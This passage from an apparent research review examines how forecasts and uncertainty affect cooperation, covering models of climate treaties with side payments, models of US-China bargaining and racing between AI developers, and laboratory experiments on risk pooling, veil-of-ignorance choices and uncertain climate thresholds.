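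Finus and Pintassilgo consider it most realistic to assume that both the size and the distribution of the benefits are uncertain. When each country's *b* varies independently, partial learning is always better than no learning. Full learning is the worst of the three with fewer than 29 countries and the best with 32 or more. It still produces a smaller coalition on average, but its members tend to be the countries that benefit most and so abate most. With enough countries, this advantage outweighs the loss of members.

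Countries may also be unsure which of them can cut pollution cheaply. Knowing this helps a treaty because members can assign more of the cuts to countries with low costs. In the 2010 paper, Finus and Pintassilgo find that partial learning about costs gives the highest combined payoff. Full learning again reduces the coalition to two countries, here the two with the highest costs. Full learning is worse than no learning when there are seven countries or fewer, but better when there are more.

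The case for ignorance is therefore clearest when countries know the total benefit but not how it will be divided. In other settings, even this kind of uncertainty can prevent agreement. Finus and Pintassilgo cite work by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik on how a trade reform that benefits a country overall may fail because nobody can identify the winners and losers in advance.

### Paying countries to stay

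In the example with benefits of 1, 2 and 3, payments between countries can keep the low-benefit country in the treaty. The three countries' payoffs from leaving add up to 51, and the treaty produces 54, so each country can get what it would get by leaving, with a surplus of 3 left over. If they divide the surplus equally, their payoffs are 11.5, 19 and 23.5. The high-benefit country pays 12.5, of which 11.5 goes to the low-benefit country and 1 to the middle one. With these payments, all three countries cooperate and learning no longer does harm.

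Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, proves that three countries can always arrange such side payments in this model, whatever their benefits. He attributes Na and Shin's result to their omission of side payments.

Finus and Pintassilgo apply the same principle to coalitions of any size. Each member receives what it would get by leaving, plus a share of what remains of the coalition's combined payoff. The size of these shares does not affect which coalitions are stable. If the combined payoff is less than the total its members could get by leaving, no set of payments among them can make the coalition stable.

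With more countries, differences between them help hold a treaty together. Side payments cannot keep four identical countries in a treaty, but they can keep four with benefits of 1, 2, 3 and 9. After each member received what it could get by leaving, 12.5 would be left over. If the largest benefit were 8 instead of 9, the total would fall short by 1. Without a treaty, the country with a benefit of 9 would abate 9 units, while the others would stop at 1, 2 and 3. It has a lot to gain by paying them to do more, because their next units cost far less than its own.

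Countries cannot form such a coalition until they know who benefits most, so payments can make learning helpful instead of harmful. Finus and Pintassilgo find that when only the distribution of benefits is uncertain, full learning with payments gives a higher combined payoff than no learning if there are ten or more countries, but still a somewhat lower one if there are four to nine. When only the distribution of costs is uncertain, payments make full learning as good as partial learning and better than no learning. When both the size and the distribution of benefits are uncertain, full learning with payments is the best of the three scenarios for five or more countries.

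Countries could make these payments indirectly by trading permits to pollute, as Finus and Pintassilgo suggest. A country that needed persuading to join would receive extra permits, which it could sell. The payments may be politically impossible, though, because the countries that benefit most have to compensate those that benefit least. Kolstad gives the example of a climate treaty that mainly benefits the global South while the North bears the cost. For every country to gain, the South would have to pay the North.

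### Risk-averse countries

Risk aversion made the two households want to avoid a forecast before signing, but it has the opposite effect in the pollute-or-abate model. Climate damage in this model affects all countries alike, so they cannot insure one another.

Ulph and colleagues repeated their 500,000 simulations with different degrees of risk aversion. On their scale, zero means indifference to risk, and 0.5 corresponds to the square-root rule used for the households.

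| Degree of risk aversion | No learning best | Partial learning best | Full learning best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 2% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 36% | 2% | 62% |
| 2.5 | 17% | 2% | 81% |
| 10 | 4% | 4% | 92% |

Risk-averse countries that cannot learn the true harm give more weight to the worst case. In the twenty-country example, a very risk-averse coalition would abate with only two members, as if it knew that the harm would be 0.5. Because a stable coalition is no larger than it needs to be, membership under no learning shrinks from four towards two. Under full learning, by contrast, ten countries join when the harm turns out to be low.

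The pattern persisted when Ulph and colleagues used another standard formula for risk aversion. They suggest it may explain why governments took so long to get from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement. Their model shows that waiting could have been rational, but they do not test whether governments waited for this reason. The result also comes from the version in which countries cannot adjust their efforts by degrees once they know the harm.

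### If countries can change their minds

Under partial learning in the three-country example, the low-benefit country joins expecting to get 18 and then learns that it will get nothing. It would get 10.5 by leaving, but it cannot leave in this model. The treaty is self-enforcing when countries join, but it has to be binding after that.

Kolstad and Ulph relate partial and full learning to an earlier two-period model by Ulph. Partial learning corresponds to a treaty with fixed membership, and full learning to one that countries can join or leave once they know the facts.

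Side payments after full learning remove the need to hold a disappointed country to its promise, but another country has to make them. In the example, the high-benefit country must pay 12.5, which is more than half of what it keeps. Finus and Pintassilgo assume that countries commit themselves to the payments and that the transfers themselves cost nothing. They also assume that all countries hold the same beliefs about the evidence, so none disputes how much each gains.

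The results depend heavily on how the other members respond when a country leaves. Fujita considers a harsher rule, under which a departure ends all cooperation. Any number of countries can then cooperate fully, both before and after learning, although after learning they need side payments. In the three-country example, the countries' payoffs without a treaty add up to 29, so they would have a surplus of 25 to divide instead of 3.

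Kolstad points out, however, that the threat to end all cooperation may not be credible. If the low-benefit country left, the other two would have 30 between them if they kept cooperating and 23.5 if they stopped, so they would have to give up 6.5 to punish a country that had already left.

In *Three Essays on International Environmental Agreements*, Mohr (2014) models countries that deal with one another indefinitely and studies threats they would be willing to carry out. If one country cheats, some of the others abate less for one period while the cheater does its full share, and then everyone returns to cooperation. The countries that abate less save money, so they have a reason to carry out the punishment. Full cooperation still requires great patience. In Asheim and Holtsmark's model, which Mohr extends, 200 countries can sustain it only if they value next period's payoffs at least 99%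 as much as this period's.

Mohr finds that uncertainty about the size of the benefits makes full cooperation easier to sustain. A country may have to decide whether to cheat before it knows the benefit of abatement, while the others may know it by the time they punish. On average, this makes the punishment more severe than deterrence requires, so less patient countries will also keep to the treaty. Learning the benefit beforehand removes this extra deterrence and can therefore weaken a treaty in Mohr's model, although in Finus and Pintassilgo's model it helps members decide how much to abate.

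Whether every country joins also depends on how many there are. Na and Shin's treaty includes everybody before learning only because their model has three countries. Kolstad and Ulph call this result an artifact, since no more than three would join in a larger group. With ten countries, seven would stay out even before learning. Other assumptions can produce larger treaties. Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2014), in *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty*, let countries' own pollution affect the chance of a sudden jump in damage. They find that this may increase participation, and that full cooperation is possible only with this kind of uncertainty.

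Most of these models compare the coalitions countries would end up with and largely leave out how hard the negotiations would be. Young's claim was partly about the negotiations, and Kolstad notes that the difficulty of reaching agreement is hard to quantify. A forecast could spare countries years of argument, or cause new arguments, without changing which coalition is stable.

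## Models of power sharing and racing between AI developers

In most of the treaty models, countries care only about their average result. That is a strange assumption for a race to build powerful AI, which might leave one side with nearly everything and the other with nearly nothing. Forethought therefore treats a bargain between the United States and China as a kind of insurance, like the contract between the two households but with far larger stakes.

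Each country would be insuring against the other gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, count a lead as decisive only if its holder can keep it indefinitely. They doubt that AI could provide such a lead, because the leader would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would require meeting several demanding technical conditions at once. Forethought's model assumes that exactly one of the two countries will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

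### How much there is to share

In the model, the winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both countries agree that the United States will win with probability *p*. Each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The winner's utility is 4 and the loser's is 0.

Without a deal, the expected utility of the United States is 4*p* and China's is 4(1 − *p*). The certainty equivalents are 10^(4*p*) and 10^(4(1 − *p*)), so:

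surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

| Probability that the US wins (*p*) | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

At even odds, each country values the race at only 100 units, so both would prefer any split that gives them more. An even split gives each 5,000 units, which has a utility of about 3.7. The United States will accept this as long as 4*p* is no higher than 3.7, so its chance of winning can be up to about 92%. China has the same limit, so both countries will accept an even split when *p* is between about 8% and 92%. The two households stopped agreeing to an equal pool at 56% because they had much less to lose.

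### Why waiting is costly

Forethought argues that the two countries should sign as early as possible, even if one is already ahead. If they see the same evidence and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, neither can expect *p* to drift up or down, because their current estimate would already include any change they expected. But new evidence will still move it.

Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, which makes the surplus 8,409. News next year will change that chance to either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus will then be either 9,353 or 6,016, averaging 7,685. The possible loss is larger than the possible gain because the surplus shrinks faster the further *p* is from one half. A curve with this shape is called concave, and by Jensen's inequality, spreading *p* around its present value always lowers the curve's average height.

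The expected surplus falls by 724 in this example, but the countries lose less than that by waiting, because a deal signed after the news would still divide all 10,000 units. If they always share the surplus equally, signing now gives the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. Waiting gives the United States either 5,308 or 6,989, and China the rest. These gambles are worth as much as a guaranteed 6,091 units to the United States and 3,759 to China, so the two countries together lose the equivalent of about 150 units by waiting. They would lose the entire surplus only if the news settled who would win.

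The example also shows why the leader may want to delay. The United States would gain about 300 units by waiting, while China would lose about 450. Forethought finds the same pattern and suggests that the weaker side compensate the stronger one for signing early. China could offer the United States 6,148 units now, the average of what the United States would get by waiting. A risk-averse government prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average, so the United States would prefer the offer to waiting, and China would prefer keeping the remaining 3,852.

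### If the countries disagree about the odds

Now suppose each country thinks it has an 80% chance of winning. Each values the race at 1,585 units, which leaves a surplus of 6,830. They can reach a deal even if each puts its chances at 92%. At 95%, each would demand 6,310 units, and together their demands would exceed the total available. If a forecast then led both to believe the odds were even, there would be a surplus of 9,800.

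The argument against waiting also depends on shared beliefs. If both countries are confident of winning, each expects the coming evidence to convince the other, and so expects better terms later. Both may therefore put off a deal that would benefit them now.

Secrecy can cause disagreement too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites work by Meirowitz and Sartori in which states hide their military capabilities to get better terms, even when this makes war more likely. In Forethought's model, a country that secretly knew it was almost certain to win would reject an even split, and its refusal would reveal what it knew.

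### If losing is less terrible

The size of the surplus depends on how much the countries fear losing. With the square-root utility used for the households, the surplus would be 49% of the total at even odds instead of 98%, and 18% at *p* = 0.9 instead of 60%. An even split would be possible only if *p* were between about 0.3 and 0.7. If both countries cared only about their average result, they would neither gain by sharing nor lose by waiting.

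These results also depend on the assumption that the loser keeps one unit. If the loser kept 100 units, the surplus under logarithmic utility would fall to 80% at even odds and to 3.5% at *p* = 0.99. If the loser kept nothing, its utility would be infinitely low, and each country would accept any share, however small, to avoid any chance of losing. Nobody knows what a defeated power would keep, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

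The countries would also gain less from a deal if a decisive strategic advantage might be impossible. Suppose there is an even chance that neither can get one, in which case each would have 5,000 units without a treaty. If the countries are equally likely to win the race, each one's certainty equivalent without a deal rises from 100 to 707. The surplus from a deal is still 86% of the total, so this doubt alone does not undermine the case for one.

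### If the terms are fixed

China could offer better terms in return for an early signature only if the terms were flexible. Suppose the two governments can agree only to an even split, perhaps because voters or generals would accept nothing else. The United States has an 80% chance of winning, and news will change this to either 65% or 95%. It would sign at 65% and race at 95%. Waiting for the news is therefore worth 5,617 units to the United States, so it refuses to sign now for 5,000. The delay reduces China's expected value from 5,000 units to 89.

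Even with flexible terms, a promise to hand over resources that nobody yet owns may not persuade the leader. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on technology races, considers a transfer that could happen sooner and goes from the leader to the laggard. The leading country shares other technical discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up the dangerous technology. This pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for leading are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries.

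### If the winner can break its word

Under an even split, the winner could gain 5,000 units by breaking the treaty. If both countries expect the winner to do so, each still values its prospects at 100 units, the same as without a treaty. Forethought suggests several ways AI might help enforce a treaty, but also points out that a deal can be worth making even if it might not hold. If the countries are equally likely to win, a treaty with a 50% chance of surviving would be worth 707 units to each.

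That figure assumes that signing leaves the odds of winning unchanged. A country that trusted the treaty and slowed down would fall behind one that secretly kept going, so a treaty likely to fail could be worse than no treaty.

### What racing teams know about one another

Forethought's model treats the race as a lottery that harms only the loser. Other models include the danger that developers will neglect safety to win. The best known of these, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

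Each team in this model has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than reducing safety does.

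Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a greater risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is μ/(2*e*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

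If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), so weak teams take the most risk. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, and its safety is the gap between them divided by *e*. In both cases, 1 is again the maximum. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (μ) | No information | Own capability only | Both capabilities |
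|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. Public information is usually the most dangerous condition, but it is safer than private information when enmity and the importance of skill (μ) are both low. With private information, a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak, which becomes rare as μ rises. With public information, the winner is reckless whenever the second team is close behind, which remains fairly common.

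Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a formula in which the leader only has better odds:

probability that state 1 wins = e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' scores. The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

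Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that no information is always at least as safe as private information. Whether public information is safer than private depends on *m*, which sets how much a small lead counts. In the case they plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. When small leads count for little, states that are close together have less reason to cut corners, while weak states can still tell from public information when they are too far behind to compete.

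They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In response, the United States quickly built intercontinental missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, public knowledge made the United States hurry, because the launch of Sputnik showed that it was narrowly behind. These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because they differ in much more than what each side knew.

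A forecast that a technology will work can also make a race more dangerous, even if it gives no information about who is ahead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible, and the United States greatly increased its spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in *m*. They warn that even unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could raise risk in the same way.

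### Watching for secret progress

The teams in these models choose how careful to be, but they cannot agree to stop and then watch whether the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for AI developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up.

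Each firm can advance at any speed from zero to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, after which a disaster may end both firms' profits at any time. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Pacing means that both firms advance only as fast as safety research.

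Suppose first that each firm sees the other's progress immediately and that the risk of disaster is constant once the leader is ahead of safety research. If this risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, because each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the risk is between that limit and (1 − *g*)α, both pacing and racing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. Above the higher limit, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

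Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new models until they deploy them. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing is now possible only if the delay before deployment is short enough, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the example with a risk of 0.75, the longest workable delay would let a cheating firm raise its profits by about 30% before its rival's response took effect. If the risk is high enough, pacing is an equilibrium with any delay, but so is racing by both firms. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which also models a race between two firms, finds that a firm that has stopped loses from any delay before its rival stops.

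Transparency helps here because the firms can respond to cheating by racing too. The teams in Armstrong's model choose just once, after learning their rivals' capabilities, so they can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. In practice, a report on a developer's unreleased models could show that a race is close, which encourages recklessness, but it could also give rivals enough confidence in one another to slow down.

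### When everyone knows who will lead

Patell and Guest ask how the United States, if it expects to lead in AI, could credibly promise its rivals restraint. Rivals that fear the United States will use AI to threaten their survival may attack before it can. Patell and Guest conclude that such a promise is hardest to make credible when it is certain that the United States alone will gain the new capabilities.

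In the formal model, a rival does not know whether the United States is restrained or aggressive. The United States sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to go to war. If there is no war, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. A promise backed by a future penalty works only if the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain by breaking the promise. Spending money in advance does not show restraint, because an aggressive government would also pay to avoid a war that might prevent it from dominating later.

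Even a sincere promise may fail if American leaders could change. The rival will hold back only if the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive is at most *c*/*V*, where *c* is the harm from war now and *V* is the harm from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the limit is 10%.

Uncertainty makes this limit easier to meet. Suppose the rival sees a 30% chance that the United States would abuse a decisive strategic advantage. If it is sure that the United States will gain one, it attacks. If it sees only a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would then gain it, the overall chance of abuse is 7.5% and the rival holds back. Patell and Guest argue for the benefits of uncertainty informally, because the United States always gains the advantage in their formal model. They add that a rival expecting to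 catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

They propose combining several measures, such as stronger congressional control over the use of force and AI systems designed to respect other countries' sovereignty. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a penalty that looks enormous today might do little to deter a country that powerful AI had made far richer.

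In Forethought's model, China is willing to accept a tiny share of resources if a forecast shows that it will almost certainly lose the race. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival can also go to war, and a forecast that it will almost certainly lose gives it more reason to do so. When China is almost certain to lose (*p* = 0.99), both countries would still prefer some division of resources to a race, but China would have to trust a partner that expected it would soon be able to take everything.

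## Laboratory experiments on pooling, choosing rules and uncertain thresholds

In most of these models, people calculate their own interests correctly and pursue nothing else. Experimenters can test whether real people behave this way by paying volunteers to make similar choices. They can also assign good and bad prospects at random, so that a person's prospects don't depend on how cautious they are. In real insurance markets, cautious people may both run lower risks and buy more cover, which hides the effect of knowing one's risk.

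### Pooling when everyone knows the odds

Tausch, Potters and Riedl (2013), in *An Experimental Investigation of Risk Sharing and Adverse Selection*, put 120 students at Maastricht University into groups of three. Each student faced a gamble, such as an even chance of 130 points or 20 points, worth €5.20 and €0.80. Before the draw, each chose what percentage of the outcome to put into a common pool. The students divided the pool in proportion to these percentages, regardless of the amounts paid in. If two students pooled everything and the third pooled half, the first two would each get 40% of the pool and the third 20%. A student with a better gamble than the others could therefore expect to pay in more than they got back.

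Everyone knew everyone else's gamble. The experimenters varied how the three gambles in a group differed but kept the group's expected income the same. The last column below shows the calculated share of that income that the students pooled.

| What differed within the group | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Expected income pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (even chance of 130 or 20 for all) | 52% | 53% | 52% | 52% |
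| Spread only (150 or 0; 130 or 20; 110 or 40) | 55% | 62% | 48% | 55% |
| Average and spread (216 or 0; 130 or 20; 52 or 32) | 40% | 48% | 60% | 47% |
| Average only (80%, 50% or 20% chance of 130, otherwise 20) | 18% | 37% | 77% | 35% |

Differences in spread had little effect. When only the odds differed, the student with the best odds mostly stayed out of the pool and the one with the worst odds pooled most of what she had. The gap between them was smaller when the best gamble was also the riskiest, because its owner had more reason to want insurance.

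This resembles the Hirshleifer effect more closely than adverse selection, the term Tausch and colleagues use, because the information was public. In the first row, each student has a 50% chance of the larger sum. In the last row, it is as if the group had learned from a forecast that their chances were really 80%, 50% and 20%, and the pool is a third smaller. The comparison is indirect because no student's odds changed during a round and nobody could refuse the information.

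Student 2 had the same gamble in every row but pooled 53% when the others had it too and 37% when one of them had better odds. Students in this role expected the favoured member to pool less, and their guesses about the other two members were accurate on average. They pooled about 5 percentage points less for every 10 points less they expected the favoured member to pool. A forecast can therefore lead people to pool less even when it doesn't change their own odds.

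When gambles differ only in their odds, the favoured student should in theory pool nothing, yet the average was 18%. Fairness may explain some of this. Tausch and colleagues describe an earlier game, by Reinhard Selten and Axel Ockenfels, in which three players decided before a draw how much they would give the losers if they won, and most were willing to give something. But when the gambles were identical, the students pooled too little. Risk-averse students who expected the others to join should have pooled everything, and on average they pooled about 30 percentage points less than their own attitudes and beliefs implied. The students responded to the odds in the predicted direction, but less than predicted.

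Private information also had a weaker effect than theory predicted in *Competitive Insurance Markets and Adverse Selection in the Lab*, an experiment published by the Montreal research centre CIRANO. Insurers competed for high-risk and low-risk clients. When they could offer only full insurance, theory predicted that every low-risk client would drop out, but only some did. The experimenters then let insurers offer partial cover as well, which in theory should appeal to low-risk clients and so lead the two groups to buy different contracts. Adding partial cover did not significantly reduce the number who dropped out, and high-risk and low-risk clients kept buying the same contracts.

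Some high-risk clients turned down full insurance that was cheaper than their risk justified, while some low-risk clients paid more for it than it should have been worth to them. The experimenters conclude that clients distorted the probabilities and so saw their risks as more alike than they were. People who misjudge their own odds this way may also underreact to a forecast, so an agreement could survive a forecast that should have ended it.

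### Refusing a test that insurers will see

No laboratory experiment seems to have tested the Hirshleifer effect directly. In a simple test, experimenters would offer pairs of people a contract to share a loss, show some pairs a public forecast before they could sign, and ask others in advance how much they would pay to prevent the forecast.

The closest experiment, in *How is the Trade-off between Adverse Selection and Discrimination Risk Affected* (Bardey, De Donder and Mantilla, 2017), compared two rules for genetic tests. Under a disclosure duty, people who take a test must show insurers the result, so a bad result makes their cover more expensive or unavailable. Under a consent law, they can hide a bad result. Far fewer participants took the test under the disclosure duty, as one would expect if they understood that the result could prevent them from getting insurance.

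The difference between the two rules may have another cause. A consent law makes testing more attractive because people can use a good result and conceal a bad one. High take-up under that law could explain much of the difference, even if few people feared disclosure. Each participant also decided only about their own test. The two households in the earlier example could not protect themselves by declining a test, because one public forecast revealed the fate of both.

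### Keeping a rule after the veil lifts

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested whether people who choose a rule behind a veil of ignorance still want it once they know their positions. The researchers, at the AI company DeepMind and the University of Oxford, recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

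Each participant joined what looked like a group of four people harvesting trees, but computer programs controlled the other three. A random draw gave each player a field, ranging from sparse to dense. The participant then chose a rule for an AI assistant that would add to the harvest. It could either help the players with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

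In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil, who did not know their field, were more likely to choose to help the worst off. In the largest study of the basic game, with 890 participants, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6. Most participants behind the veil chose to protect the worst off, as Rawls had predicted, rather than maximise the total, as Harsanyi had expected, but these were the only two options. Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments by Frohlich and others in which people preferred a mixture of the two, maximising the total while guaranteeing a minimum.

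After the harvest, the program drew a new field for each participant and asked which rule they would choose for another round. The interesting cases are the people who had benefited from their first choice and would now lose from it. In the study of 890, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off kept that rule after drawing a good field, compared with 30% of those who had known their field when they first chose it. Of those who had chosen the largest harvest and then drew a bad field, only 29% kept that rule if they had chosen behind the veil, and 33% if they had not.

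Part of the gap between 66% and 30% may come from who chose the rule. A woman who already knew that her field was sparse could choose to help the worst off out of self-interest, and would then switch after drawing a dense one. Behind the veil, it was less clear which rule served a woman's own interest, so more of those who chose this rule probably believed in it. The veil may have changed who chose the rule more than how firmly people held to it.

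Participants also lost no money by keeping the rule, because the second round was hypothetical, yet a third of those who had chosen it behind the veil gave it up. Each participant chose alone, but that rate could be serious where several parties must consent. Helping the worst off works against two of the four players. If each of those two independently kept the rule with a probability of 66%, both would keep it in only 44% of groups.

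Weidinger and colleagues think that people kept the rule because of fairness rather than fear of a bad draw. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for their attitudes to risk. People who mentioned fairness were also more likely to keep a choice that had turned out to disadvantage them. If people accept a rule out of fairness, a forecast removes less of their reason for accepting it than if they only wanted insurance. But participants explained their choices after making them and seeing the harvest, so some may have cited fairness to justify a choice they had made for other reasons.

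The effect depended on how the game was set up. When participants knew that the other players were computer programs, the veil still influenced their first choice but had no clear effect on whether they kept it. When the rules appeared only as bar charts labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B", the veil had no significant effect on either decision. Both studies had only about 200 usable participants, so they could have missed a real effect. Still, a phrase such as "most disadvantaged" may have prompted some of the concern for fairness in the other studies. According to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers want to test whether the results hold for other uses of AI and in other regions and cultures.

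### A danger point that nobody can locate

Better prediction has the opposite effect when people must act together to avoid a common danger. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on twenty chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every player in the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15.

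With a threshold of 150, the players could contribute 15 chips each and finish with €32.50 each. If nobody contributed, they would each finish with €16. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150. The others knew only a range centred on 150, and a computer drew the exact number after they had contributed. Even with the widest range, from 100 to 200, a group could be sure of reaching the threshold by contributing every chip, which would leave each player with €30.

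Cooperation was therefore always worthwhile for the group, but it was worthwhile for an individual only if the range was narrow enough. Suppose the others have contributed so much that one more €1 chip will make the group completely safe. The chip costs its owner €0.95, since she gets €0.05 back. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width *w*, withholding the chip adds 1/*w* to the probability of disaster, which costs her €15/*w* on average. This is more than €0.95 only if *w* is below about 15.8. With a range of 10, withholding the chip saves her €0.95 but costs her €1.50 on average. With a range of 20, it costs her only €0.75, so she does better by keeping her money.

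| Possible thresholds | Groups that avoided disaster (out of 10) | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 for certain; 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed at almost exactly the level of uncertainty the calculation predicted. Narrowing the range from 100 to 20 did not help any group reach the threshold, but narrowing it to 10 gave every group a reasonable chance of doing so. Scientists could thus spend years improving a forecast of a dangerous threshold without making cooperation any easier, and then find that a small further improvement made it much easier. Even a precise forecast does not guarantee success, because a player who expects nobody else to contribute still has no reason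 to contribute enough to matter. Two of the ten groups that knew the threshold failed to reach it.

What is uncertain also matters. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that players who knew where the threshold was cooperated just as well when they were unsure how much damage crossing it would do. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes a similar experiment in which every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Groups did worst when they knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities of its possible values.

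All ten players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game faced the same loss. They could learn from a forecast how much they had to do, but none of them could learn that they would gain if the group failed. The Maastricht students, by contrast, could see from their odds exactly who would subsidise whom.

### A warning halfway through

Barrett and Dannenberg's players had the same information throughout, but a real forecast would improve while countries were already cutting emissions or failing to. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a longer game with 240 people from the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of what they had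 left. Before the sixth round, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range where the threshold could lie.

| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

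Only the precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding disaster rose from 42% to 61%, but with only ten groups in each condition, the difference was not statistically significant. Groups given the precise warning could have guaranteed their safety by contributing $132, or $22 a player, but only two in ten did so. The rest seem to have aimed for the middle of the range. A group that contributed exactly $120 saved $2 a player but still had an even chance of disaster.

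A more accurate forecast may also show that a group must contribute more than it expected. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a follow-up with 750 online participants in groups of five. Some groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, some of these groups learned that it was really between 145 and 155. They contributed much more from then on, but only 36% of them reached 150 tokens. A group could contribute at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so one that had contributed less than 50 by then could no longer reach 150. Among groups that had known from the start only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, 28% reached 150, which was not a significant difference.

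Certainty helped less when the task was harder. Every group that knew the threshold was 100 tokens reached it, but only 64% of groups reached a known threshold of 150, which required three-quarters of their money. Pledges were useful only if players could revise them. In the follow-up, players' initial pledges did not predict how much their group would contribute, but their pledges halfway through generally did.

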